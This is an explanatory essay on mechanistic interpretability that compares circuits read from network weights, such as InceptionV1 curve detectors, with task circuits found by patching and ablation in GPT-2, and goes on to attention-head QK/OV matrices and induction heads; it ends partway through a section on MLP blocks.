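# Two definitions of a transformer circuit: circuits read from weights and circuits found by intervention on a task

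## Weights, activations and interventions: the background

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. The field uses the word "circuit" in two ways. A weight-based circuit is a set of features (properties of the input that a network represents) and the learned weights between them. A task circuit is a subgraph of a model's components that causes a behaviour on a chosen set of prompts.

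*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses the weight-based definition and gives examples from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and the circuit for one of these curve detectors consists of earlier line and curve detectors and the weights that connect them to it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) applies the task-based definition to GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and the circuit is the group of components that produces this prediction.

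Newer definitions often cover both meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes may be components or features and whose edges represent information flow or transformation. An edge could therefore be a weight stored in the model or an effect measured while running it.

### Weights, activations and features

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they are the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes between an input and its output, so they change with the input. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. In that analogy, activations are the contents of the program's memory during a single run.

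A single neuron shows the difference between weights and activations. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In InceptionV1 that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 2 and −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, so the neuron's activation is 5. With the same weights, inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so the activation is 0.

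The weights alone therefore show how each input pushes this neuron up or down, for every input it could receive, but not whether the neuron is active on any given one. Recording activations shows exactly what happened on the recorded inputs, and we have to guess about the rest. Weights are appealing because they are general. A weight fixes how strongly one unit acts directly on another, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that this holds in every context.

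Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers. A layer with *n* neurons has *n* activations, which together define a point in *n*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the simplest case.

Researchers look for features in directions. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives "this part of the image contains a curve" and "this text is Python code" as examples of features. The usual hypothesis is that a network represents each feature as a direction, and that the feature's strength is how far the activations extend along it. If a two-neuron layer represented "curve" as the direction (0.6, 0.8), activations of 5 and 0 would give the curve feature a strength of 0.6×5 + 0.8×0 = 3.

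Many of the neurons that Olah and colleagues examined seem to stand for one feature each, but InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a neuron is "polysemantic", and a weight leading into it has no single meaning.

Early papers use "feature" both for a property of the input and for the network's internal representation of that property. According to a reply in the forum thread *What is a circuit?*, some researchers now call the representation a "latent" and keep "feature" for the property.

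### How a transformer computes

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which take in text and predict what comes next. Each position in the text can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000.
2. The embedding looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds another learned vector for its position.
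3. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. Each token position has its own stream.
4. An attention layer, made up of 12 attention heads working in parallel, moves information from earlier positions to later ones and adds its output to the stream.
5. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") processes each position separately. It maps the stream to 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream.
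6. Steps 4 and 5 happen 12 times, with different weights each time.
7. The unembedding turns the final stream at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The additions in steps 4 and 5 make transformers easier to analyze in parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. A head in the tenth layer can therefore read what a head in the second layer wrote, even if no layer in between used it. The outputs of the heads within a layer are also added together, so each head can be studied separately.

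Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, and each head uses the input to determine which positions to move it from. At every position, the head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get two shorter vectors, a query and a key. It then scores the query at each position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns each query's scores into positive shares that add up to one. The table of these shares for all pairs of positions is the attention pattern. The head also computes a third vector at each position, the value. It averages the values according to the shares and adds the result to the residual stream.

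All the matrices in this procedure are weights. Elhage and colleagues show that they combine into two, a QK matrix that governs where the head attends and an OV matrix that governs what it writes. The attention pattern is an activation, so the same head, with the same weights, may attend almost entirely to the word "Mary" in one sentence and to some other position in the next.

### Computational graphs and granularity

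A computational graph represents this calculation. Its nodes are parts of the model, and an edge runs from one node to another when the later node takes the earlier one's output as input. Nanda points out that a transformer's graph is dense because each layer takes in the sum of everything before it, so every component has an edge from every component in earlier layers. Someone who names a circuit picks out a few of these nodes and edges.

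The number of nodes depends on the granularity, which is the size of the unit that the researcher treats as one node. GPT-2 small has 24 nodes if each attention layer and each MLP block is one node, and 156 if its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks are counted separately. Splitting the MLP blocks into neurons replaces those 12 nodes with 36,864. Wang and colleagues treated a head at one token position as a node, so the same head at two positions counts twice. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that in image networks a node can be a whole feature channel, which is one detector applied across the entire image.

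The network's structure does not determine which components should be nodes. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, since both neurons and heads can respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in an image network can plausibly stand for one feature, but a head in GPT-2 small writes into a space of 64 dimensions, and Nanda observes that there is no principled way to divide that space into single directions in advance. Using whole heads as nodes is popular partly because it avoids this problem.

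Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a circuit, though convenient, is coarser than Olah and colleagues' definition, in which the nodes are features. A researcher can establish that a head matters for a task without knowing what the head represents.

### Activation patching and ablation

To find out which nodes matter, researchers change activations and watch the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the main technique with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on a similar prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one activation, such as the output of an MLP block, with the corresponding activation from the Louvre prompt. The rest of the calculation continues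 as usual.

Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose the difference is 4 on the untouched prompt and 1 after the patch. Then the overwritten activation carried much of the information about which landmark was in the sentence. If the difference had stayed at 4, the patch would have given no evidence that this activation mattered. Repeating the experiment for every block gives a rough map of where the information is located.

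The map depends on the pair of prompts. Both of these are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so components that deal with English, or with locations in general, receive much the same values in both runs and do not show up. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead pick out the activations that carry the language. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result describes the model's behaviour only on the chosen prompts.

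The direction of the patch also matters. The "clean" prompt produces the behaviour, and the "corrupted" prompt is an altered version of it. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two tests can identify different components. If a component C works only when A and B both supply the right signal, noising either one breaks C, so noising finds both. Denoising only one doesn't restore C because the other is still wrong, so denoising them one at a time misses both, even though both are essential. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising finds both A and B, while noising them one at a time misses both.

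Researchers can also intervene on an edge, the connection between two components. In path patching, only one chosen later component receives the changed activation, while all the others receive the original value. This separates direct influence from influence that passes through other components in between.

Ablation, or knockout, is the broader term for removing a node's contribution and seeing what is lost. Because the later layers need some number in that place, removing a contribution always means replacing it, and three replacements are common. Nanda's glossary uses the example of an activation that lies between 100 and 102 on every input.

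- Zero ablation sets it to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs, here about 101.
- Resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, perhaps 100.4. This is the same operation as noising.

Zero is an arbitrary value to the model, even though it looks like the natural meaning of "removed". If an activation varies only between 100 and 102, later layers may rely on the constant 101 as an offset. Zero ablation can then severely degrade the output on every task, including tasks that never used the small variation. Wang and colleagues suspected a similar problem when zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they used means instead.

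Mean and resample ablation are gentler. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. If a head outputs a name, and the researcher averages its output over many sentences with random names, the average still shows that the head is outputting a name, but not which one. This helps isolate a narrow task, but what gets removed depends partly on the choice of reference inputs. Another weakness of mean ablation is that the average can be a value the model never produces. For example, if the real activations all lie on a circle, their average is the centre.

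The statement "the model fails without this head" is incomplete until we know what replaced the head, which reference inputs were used and how failure was measured. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave these choices implicit.

### End-to-end circuits

Nanda's glossary calls "circuit" a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term". Its intuitive definition is a part of a model that does some understandable computation, producing interpretable features from earlier interpretable features. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead defines a circuit operationally as a sparse subset of components or connections that, when preserved, recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task, under a specified intervention and evaluation.

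Nanda distinguishes a special case of the fuzzy term "circuit", the end-to-end circuit, which describes the model's whole path from input to output. The circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John is end-to-end. So is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. If "James Bond" appeared earlier in a text and "James" comes up again, the pair raises the logit for "Bond". The curve circuits of InceptionV1 are not end-to-end, because they stop at a neuron in the middle of the network that represents a curve at some angle. We can claim to understand such a circuit only if we are satisfied that the neuron really does represent that curve. An end-to-end circuit is easier to interpret at both ends because it starts with words and finishes with predictions, whose meaning is already clear.

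Task circuits have to reach the output, because researchers measure the behaviour there. Weight-based circuits may stop at an internal feature, but they can also reach the output. Elhage and colleagues give the smallest possible example, a transformer with no attention layers or MLP blocks. Its whole path from the current token to the next token's logits is the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, which is the same for every input.

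## Circuits read from the weights of a vision model

Researchers who look at the weights of an image classifier usually stop at the first layer. Those weights apply directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels, so researchers can draw them as small pictures. A weight deeper in the network connects one neuron to another, and it means little until we know what both neurons respond to. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about the work on InceptionV1, therefore divides reverse engineering into two difficult steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them.

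### The 2020 definition

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a "computational subgraph": some of a network's features, together with the weights that connect those features in the trained model. The glossary to their essay gives exact rules:

- A node is a neuron or a direction in one layer.
- Two nodes have an edge between them if they are in adjacent layers.
- If both nodes are neurons, the edge carries the weight between them. If they are directions n₁ and n₂, it carries the number n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of all weights from the earlier layer to the later one.
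- In a convolutional layer, the edge carries a grid of weights, one for each relative position.

To illustrate the rule for directions, suppose each layer has two neurons. The first neuron in the earlier layer has weights 2 and −1 to the two later neurons, and the second has weights 1 and 3. If n₁ = (0.6, 0.8), multiplying it by W gives (0.6×2 + 0.8×1, 0.6×(−1) + 0.8×3) = (2, 1.8). If n₂ = (0.8, 0.6), the edge weight is 2×0.8 + 1.8×0.6 = 2.68. When both directions are single neurons, the rule gives the ordinary weight between them, which is −1 for n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0, 1).

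For a single later neuron, this number is exactly how much one unit of the earlier feature adds to the neuron's sum before the ReLU. If n₂ combines several later neurons, each applies its own ReLU, so the number is accurate only while all their sums are positive.

The definition does not refer to any dataset, task or measurement, so two researchers who pick the same features must get the same edges, whatever images they have in mind. But they may well pick different features, because the definition does not determine which ones to use. Olah and colleagues describe their sets of features as "tightly linked", and the circuits they study often have fewer than a dozen features.

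### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each detector with the same weights at every position in the image. In a 5×5 convolution, a neuron takes as input the earlier layer's activations in a 5×5 grid of positions centered on its own. The edge between two detectors is therefore a 5×5 grid of weights.

The circuit that Olah and colleagues describe in most detail ends in a layer called mixed3b. Ten neurons in this layer detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each neuron responds to a different orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers.

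A grid of weights connects each of these early curve detectors to a full curve detector with the same orientation. The large positive weights in the grid form a curve, and the weights around it are small and negative or close to zero. Because the early detector responds to a short piece of curve, these weights excite the full detector most when short pieces of about the right orientation lie all along a longer curve, each tangent to it.

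If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so a piece of curve bent the wrong way lowers the full detector's activation. If the two orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where the orientations agree better. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the full detector. Olah and colleagues call this an "equivariant circuit". Someone who understands one member of the family mostly understands the others, which saves a lot of work.

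A simplified example has one weight per upstream neuron instead of 25. Suppose a curve detector has three inputs:

- A is an early curve detector with the same orientation, and its weight is 2.
- B is a line detector, and its weight is 1.
- C is an early curve detector with the opposite orientation, and its weight is −3.

The detector also adds a constant of −1, called a bias, before applying the ReLU.

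| Image | A | B | C | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve in the preferred orientation | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Curve in the opposite orientation | 0 | 2 | 3 | −8 | 0 |
| Straight line | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Without running the network, someone who knows the weights and what A, B and C respond to can predict a strong response to the right curve, a weak one to a line and none to the opposite curve. Olah and colleagues describe this as reading an algorithm off the weights.

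### Dog heads

InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that includes over a hundred breeds of dog, and the network has many neurons for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues trace a circuit for dog heads across four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step. At the end, neurons that take positive input from both pathways respond to a dog head facing either way.

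The grids of weights show where each part must be. For example, a head excites the neurons for a head with a neck only when it is on the correct side. This surprised Olah and colleagues, since the network could have ignored position and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They add that the diagram is incomplete, because parts of heads also influence the later detectors without going through the left and right pathways.

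### The evidence for a reading

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors really detect curves. Four of them concern only when a neuron fires. The researchers generate images that maximize its activation, collect the ImageNet photographs that activate it, draw synthetic curves, and rotate photographs to check that one detector stops firing as the next starts. These tests are about the nodes, and if they failed, the weights would have no clear meaning.

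The other three arguments use the circuit. The first is that the weights leading into the detectors implement a sensible way to detect curves, with no sign that anything else makes the detectors fire. The second is that the neurons that take input from the detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals, and use the detectors as expected. The third is that a person who understands the algorithm can implement it by hand and get a similar detector.

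None of these arguments has a numerical pass mark. Olah and colleagues compare their standard to the one used in neuroscience and concede that a curve detector might also respond to some other stimulus that is rare or has a weaker effect. But they insist that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

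In one such edit, described in Olah's talk, removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This result supports the account of the two pathways. The edit is also an ablation, so even researchers who read circuits from weights intervene on the running network to check what they have read.

The most demanding test was to write the curve circuit from scratch. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* and called the result an "artificial artificial neural network". According to Olah's talk, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. As in the natural circuit, simple edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and early curves, which feed the final curve detectors. At each stage, the program places positive weights along the tangents of the shape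 to be detected.

Cammarata and colleagues then showed synthetic curves to both networks. The handwritten neurons' activations approximated those of the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems by Nanda, says the circuit has around 50,000 parameters. It also says the researchers mostly recovered InceptionV1's original performance when they inserted the handwritten neurons into it.

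This is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient for detecting curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses only that algorithm, because two networks can respond alike to synthetic curves for different reasons. Evidence that InceptionV1 uses it has to come from inspecting the model's own weights. The copy also handles colour and texture less well than the original, and Nanda lists handwritten detectors that include colour as an open problem. Nanda also suggests testing the curve circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps activations which an explanation treats as interchangeable and checks whether the behaviour survives. Nanda expects this to be difficult for images because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create.

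### What "input-independent" means

The weight on an edge is the same for every image, but its effect on a particular image also depends on whether the earlier neuron fires and whether the later neuron's ReLU passes the sum of its inputs.

Both effects appear in the example above. When the image shows a curve in the preferred orientation, C's activation is 0, so its weight has no effect. The detector's activation would still be 7 if that weight were −30. When the image shows the opposite curve, the sum is −8 and the ReLU outputs 0. Halving C's activation raises the sum to −3.5, but the detector's activation is still 0.

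A weight shows how much a later neuron's sum rises or falls when an early detector fires at a given position. The weight alone doesn't show how often the detector fires there, or whether the change is large enough to matter.

Researchers can find out which weights matter for particular images by removing the others. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) does this for single filters, the individual detectors in a convolutional network, and finds that the subgraph needed to preserve a filter's response depends on the images, even though the weights stay the same. One filter responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, and the subgraph needed for its response to the dogs can be separated from the one needed for the cylinders. As a control, the study divided a mixture of the two kinds of image at random, and the subgraphs needed for the two halves overlapped. Even a filter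 that seems to detect only concentric circles depends on different connections for corners at different angles.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) extracts a graph of concepts from a vision transformer using learned weights that do not vary with the input. It separately extracts circuits for individual images. Only the graph is input-independent in the sense of the 2020 definition.

### Why it worked, and where it falls short

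The method depends on neurons that people can interpret. In a talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers, where the curve circuit is. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies curve-detecting features in vision transformers.

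Convolution also makes weights easier to interpret, because each weight connects two neurons at a fixed relative position. The weight for "two positions to the left" multiplies the activation two positions to the left in every image, so a grid of weights can be read as a shape.

The circuits also run between adjacent or nearly adjacent layers, so little in between complicates the reading. In the curve circuit, however, between the early and the full curve detectors, InceptionV1 compresses the earlier layer into fewer channels, called a bottleneck, and applies a ReLU before the 5×5 convolution. The published grids show the product of the bottleneck and convolution weights, which Olah and colleagues acknowledge ignores the ReLU.

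*Visualizing Weights* calls these products "expanded weights" and describes a case where they mislead. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect a change from fine to coarse texture in a particular direction, and boundary detectors take input from neurons for both directions. Suppose a fine-texture neuron connects to two of these intermediate neurons, one for each direction, with weights of 1 and −1, and both connect to a boundary detector with a weight of 1. The expanded weight from the fine-texture neuron to the boundary detector is 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0, which suggests no influence. But if the fine-texture neuron has an activation of 3 and nothing else is active, the first intermediate neuron outputs 3, the ReLU of the second turns −3 into 0, and the boundary detector receives 3.

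*Visualizing Weights* suggests looking instead at the strongest influence one neuron can have on the other, or at its influence in a particular example. Both show what the expanded weight hides. But an influence measured on one example is not a fixed property of the network.

Small weights are another gap. Researchers study each neuron's largest weights but don't have time to study its many smaller ones. These could matter together. A hundred inputs with weights of 0.05, all active at 1, contribute as much as a single such input with a weight of 5. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many small weights into the curve detectors. The handwritten version suggests that the circuit can mostly function without copying them, but *Visualizing Weights* says it is unclear how much small weights matter in general.

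Neurons with several meanings are a more basic obstacle. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately. They attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network spreads features over many neurons so that it can represent more features.

Even the curve detectors have this problem to some extent. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Some of the directions matched the known curve neurons, and others detected curves at orientations that no single neuron covered. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into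 two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. The double-curve feature shrank as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, which suggests that it was partly a product of the method.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that both the neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. Their method groups directions into blocks, and a single block stays active for curves at every angle. The block had 16 dimensions available, but patterns that repeat once, twice and three times as a curve turns through a full circle account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance.

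If they are right, the ten neurons and their weights are still real, but the neurons may not be the best nodes. The 2020 definition allows a node to be a neuron or a direction. An edge between two blocks would need a matrix of numbers, and one weight could no longer be read simply as "excites" or "inhibits".

The curve circuit is not end-to-end, so it doesn't show which label InceptionV1 will give an image. Olah and colleagues accept that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about a model's overall behaviour. They hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break the larger statements down into statements about circuits, but their examples don't come close to doing this for a complete classification.

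## Reading a transformer's weights: virtual weights and the two matrices of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues set out to read small language models from their weights, as Olah and colleagues had done with parts of InceptionV1. Elhage's group had to adapt the method because convolutional networks have nothing like an attention head, and the coordinates of a residual stream aren't neurons that a researcher can try to interpret one at a time. They began with toy transformers that have no MLP blocks and at most two attention layers, and rewrote the calculation in an equivalent form that separates the fixed weights from the parts that change with the input.

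### Virtual weights

Each layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream through a matrix of input weights and adds to it through a matrix of output weights. No weights connect one layer directly to another, but because the stream only sums the layers' outputs, we can multiply an earlier layer's output weights, W_O, by a later layer's input weights, W_I. The product W_I W_O gives the effective weight from each unit of the earlier layer to each unit of the later one. Elhage and colleagues call these "virtual weights", and they exist between any two layers, however far apart.

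Suppose the stream has two dimensions. For each unit of activation, early neuron A adds (2, 1) to the stream and early neuron B adds (0, 1). Later neuron C has input weights (3, −1) and later neuron D has (1, −2). The virtual weight from A to C is 3×2 + (−1)×1 = 5, and the other three are calculated the same way.

| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To C | 5 | −1 |
| To D | 0 | −2 |

If the embedding writes (1, 4) to the stream, A has an activation of 2 and B has an activation of 0, the stream becomes (5, 6) and C's sum is 3×5 − 6 = 9. A contributes 2×5 = 10 and the embedding contributes −1. This split is exact because there is no ReLU between A's output and C's sum. The "expanded weights" of InceptionV1 were only approximate because they skipped over a ReLU.

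A has no direct effect on D, although both use both dimensions. Layers can share a stream by writing in directions that other layers don't read. The coordinates have no meaning on their own. If we rotate the whole stream by 90 degrees, A writes (−1, 2) and C reads (1, 3), but the virtual weight is still −1 + 6 = 5.

A virtual weight covers only the direct route. Layers in between may also read what A wrote and pass on something derived from it. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' directions have to overlap. Some virtual weights, called interference weights, may be side effects of this overlap.

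### The QK and OV matrices

An attention head has four matrices of weights, which produce its queries, keys, values and output: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Let x_i be the residual stream at position i. The head scores position j for position i by taking the dot product of the query W_Q x_i and the key W_K x_j:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

The softmax turns the scores into shares A_ij, and the head then adds this to the stream at position i:

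output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The four matrices therefore matter only through two products, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768×768 matrix with a rank of at most 64, because each head's queries, keys and values are vectors of 64 numbers. Nanda's glossary points out that the numbers in those vectors are arbitrary. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K would change all the queries and keys but leave the head's behaviour the same.

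W_QK takes two residual stream vectors and returns a score, while W_OV takes one residual stream vector and returns another. The destination position affects only how much weight the head gives to each source's W_OV output.

Researchers call these matrices the "QK circuit" and the "OV circuit". In this third use of the word, a circuit is a matrix, regardless of which features or tasks it serves. Nanda uses "QK circuit" for W_QK itself, while Elhage and colleagues use it for the larger matrix made by multiplying W_QK by the embedding on both sides, which Nanda calls the "full QK circuit".

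### Path expansion and skip-trigrams

The larger matrices come from a calculation that Elhage and colleagues call path expansion. Take a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP blocks. Let t_i stand for the token at position i, W_E for the embedding and W_U for the unembedding. The stream at position i starts as W_E t_i, each head h adds its output, and the unembedding multiplies the total. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum:

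logits(i) = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

Each term is a complete path from tokens to logits, and a model with 12 heads has 13 terms. The direct path, W_U W_E, involves only the current token, so it can capture at most which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term goes through one head and, for fixed attention patterns, is a linear function of the tokens.

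The full OV matrix, W_U W_OV W_E, has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One entry is the amount that a source token adds to the logit of an output token if the head attends entirely to that source. The full QK matrix, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, has an entry for every pair of destination and source tokens, which is the score that one gives the other. (Position also affects the scores. In these toy models it enters only through the queries and keys, so it doesn't appear in the OV matrix.)

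Together, the matrices describe "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier source token and the current token jointly change the probability of a next token. Elhage and colleagues found them by searching for large entries in the matrices. One example is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in "Knesset", Israel's parliament. Another depends on how the tokenizer splits words. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit for "alph".

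The split into two matrices also predicts a specific mistake. Suppose a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In its full OV matrix, "keep" adds 4 to the logit for "mind" and 3 to the logit for "bay". The head gives "keep" a 0.5 share of its attention when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at".

| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 2.0 | 1.5 |
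| "at" | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head also wrongly promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current token can only scale the effect of "keep" up or down, so "mind" and "bay" always rise in the ratio 4 to 3. A model can avoid the error by handling the two phrases in different heads. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of real one-layer models, which is good evidence that the matrices describe what those models do.

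It is less clear whether this amounts to understanding the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one full OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to that of someone looking at a giant linear regression, who knows how the algorithm works but can't hold all of it in mind. Single entries can also be misleading. A head may have a weight of zero for a useful pattern because another head already handles it, and scores for different destination tokens aren't on a common scale.

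### A summary statistic for copying

Most heads in the one-layer models seemed to copy, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. To detect this without inspecting billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, and that number is its eigenvalue. In a full OV matrix, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads had eigenvalues strongly skewed towards positive values.

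"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" warns that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies. The matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its top left entry is −1, so attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so all-positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. The researchers also considered looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit, but none of these definitions was fully robust. They kept the eigenvalue test because it agreed with what they saw in the matrices.

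### Composition and the induction head

A second attention layer reads a stream that already contains the output of the first. An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways. Nanda illustrates them with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", where the earlier component could be any part of the model:

- **Query composition** changes what the destination position matches. An earlier component works out at "in" that a location should come next, and the later head's query uses this.
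- **Key composition** changes what a source position offers for matching. An earlier component marks "Tower" as the end of a proper noun, and the later head's key uses this.
- **Value composition** changes what the later head moves. An earlier component adds "is in Paris" to the stream at "Tower", and the later head carries it to "in".

Two heads linked by value composition act like one extra head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Query and key composition work through the later head's softmax, so they don't reduce to a single head in this way.

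Elhage and colleagues measured composition from the weights. For key composition, they multiplied the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV and divided the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Their published diagram showed one first-layer head feeding the keys of several second-layer heads, and no other composition. Olah later reported that a software bug had distorted the diagram. The corrected version still shows that connection, but it also shows more composition, including a head that attends to the last several tokens and feeds two of the same second-layer heads.

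"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used an ablation to check whether value composition could be left out of the analysis. The researchers recorded the attention patterns, ran the model again with those patterns fixed, and removed the paths that pass through two heads in succession. This intervention had little effect on the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and so helped them decide which weights to read.

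The second-layer heads that depend on key composition are induction heads. When "James" comes up again after "James Bond", the circuit continues the sequence in four steps:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from "Bond" to "James" and copies information about "James" into the stream at "Bond".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its key at "Bond" from this copied information. The key now represents the token before "Bond".
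3. At the later "James", the query represents "James" itself. It matches the key at "Bond", so the head attends there.
4. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit for "Bond".

The matching in steps 2 and 3 depends on the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E, with W_QK from the induction head and W_OV from the previous-token head. For the circuit to work, each token must score highly with itself in this matrix. The copying in step 4 depends on the induction head's full OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted that both matrices would have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for every induction head in the model. The test wasn't circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong key composition, which doesn't imply positive eigenvalues.

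The induction heads also attended to the right places when the model ran on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, although such text is nothing like the training data. We should expect this if the rule is in the weights and doesn't depend on which words tend to occur together.

Different weights can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence of another induction mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. An earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position. The induction head then uses query composition to shift that position forward by one and attends there.

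Olsson and colleagues changed the definition of an induction head so that they could study 34 transformers, many of them with MLP blocks. They define it as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. They say that analysing weights and eigenvalues is much more complicated in large models with MLP blocks, and that they could not reverse engineer induction heads in such models. When researchers report an induction head in a large model, they usually mean a head with this behaviour, as Wang and colleagues did in the circuit for their sentence about Mary and John.

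### MLP blocks and layer normalisation

MLP blocks contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but path expansion can't pass through them. Expansion works only if the effect of a sum equals the sum of the effects, which isn't true of a nonlinear function. Suppose two paths contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron with a ReLU. Together they give an output of 1, but separately they would give 3 and 0. Each path's effect on the output depends on the other path, so neither has a fixed weight to anything beyond the neuron. GeLU, the smoother function that many language models use, causes the same problem.

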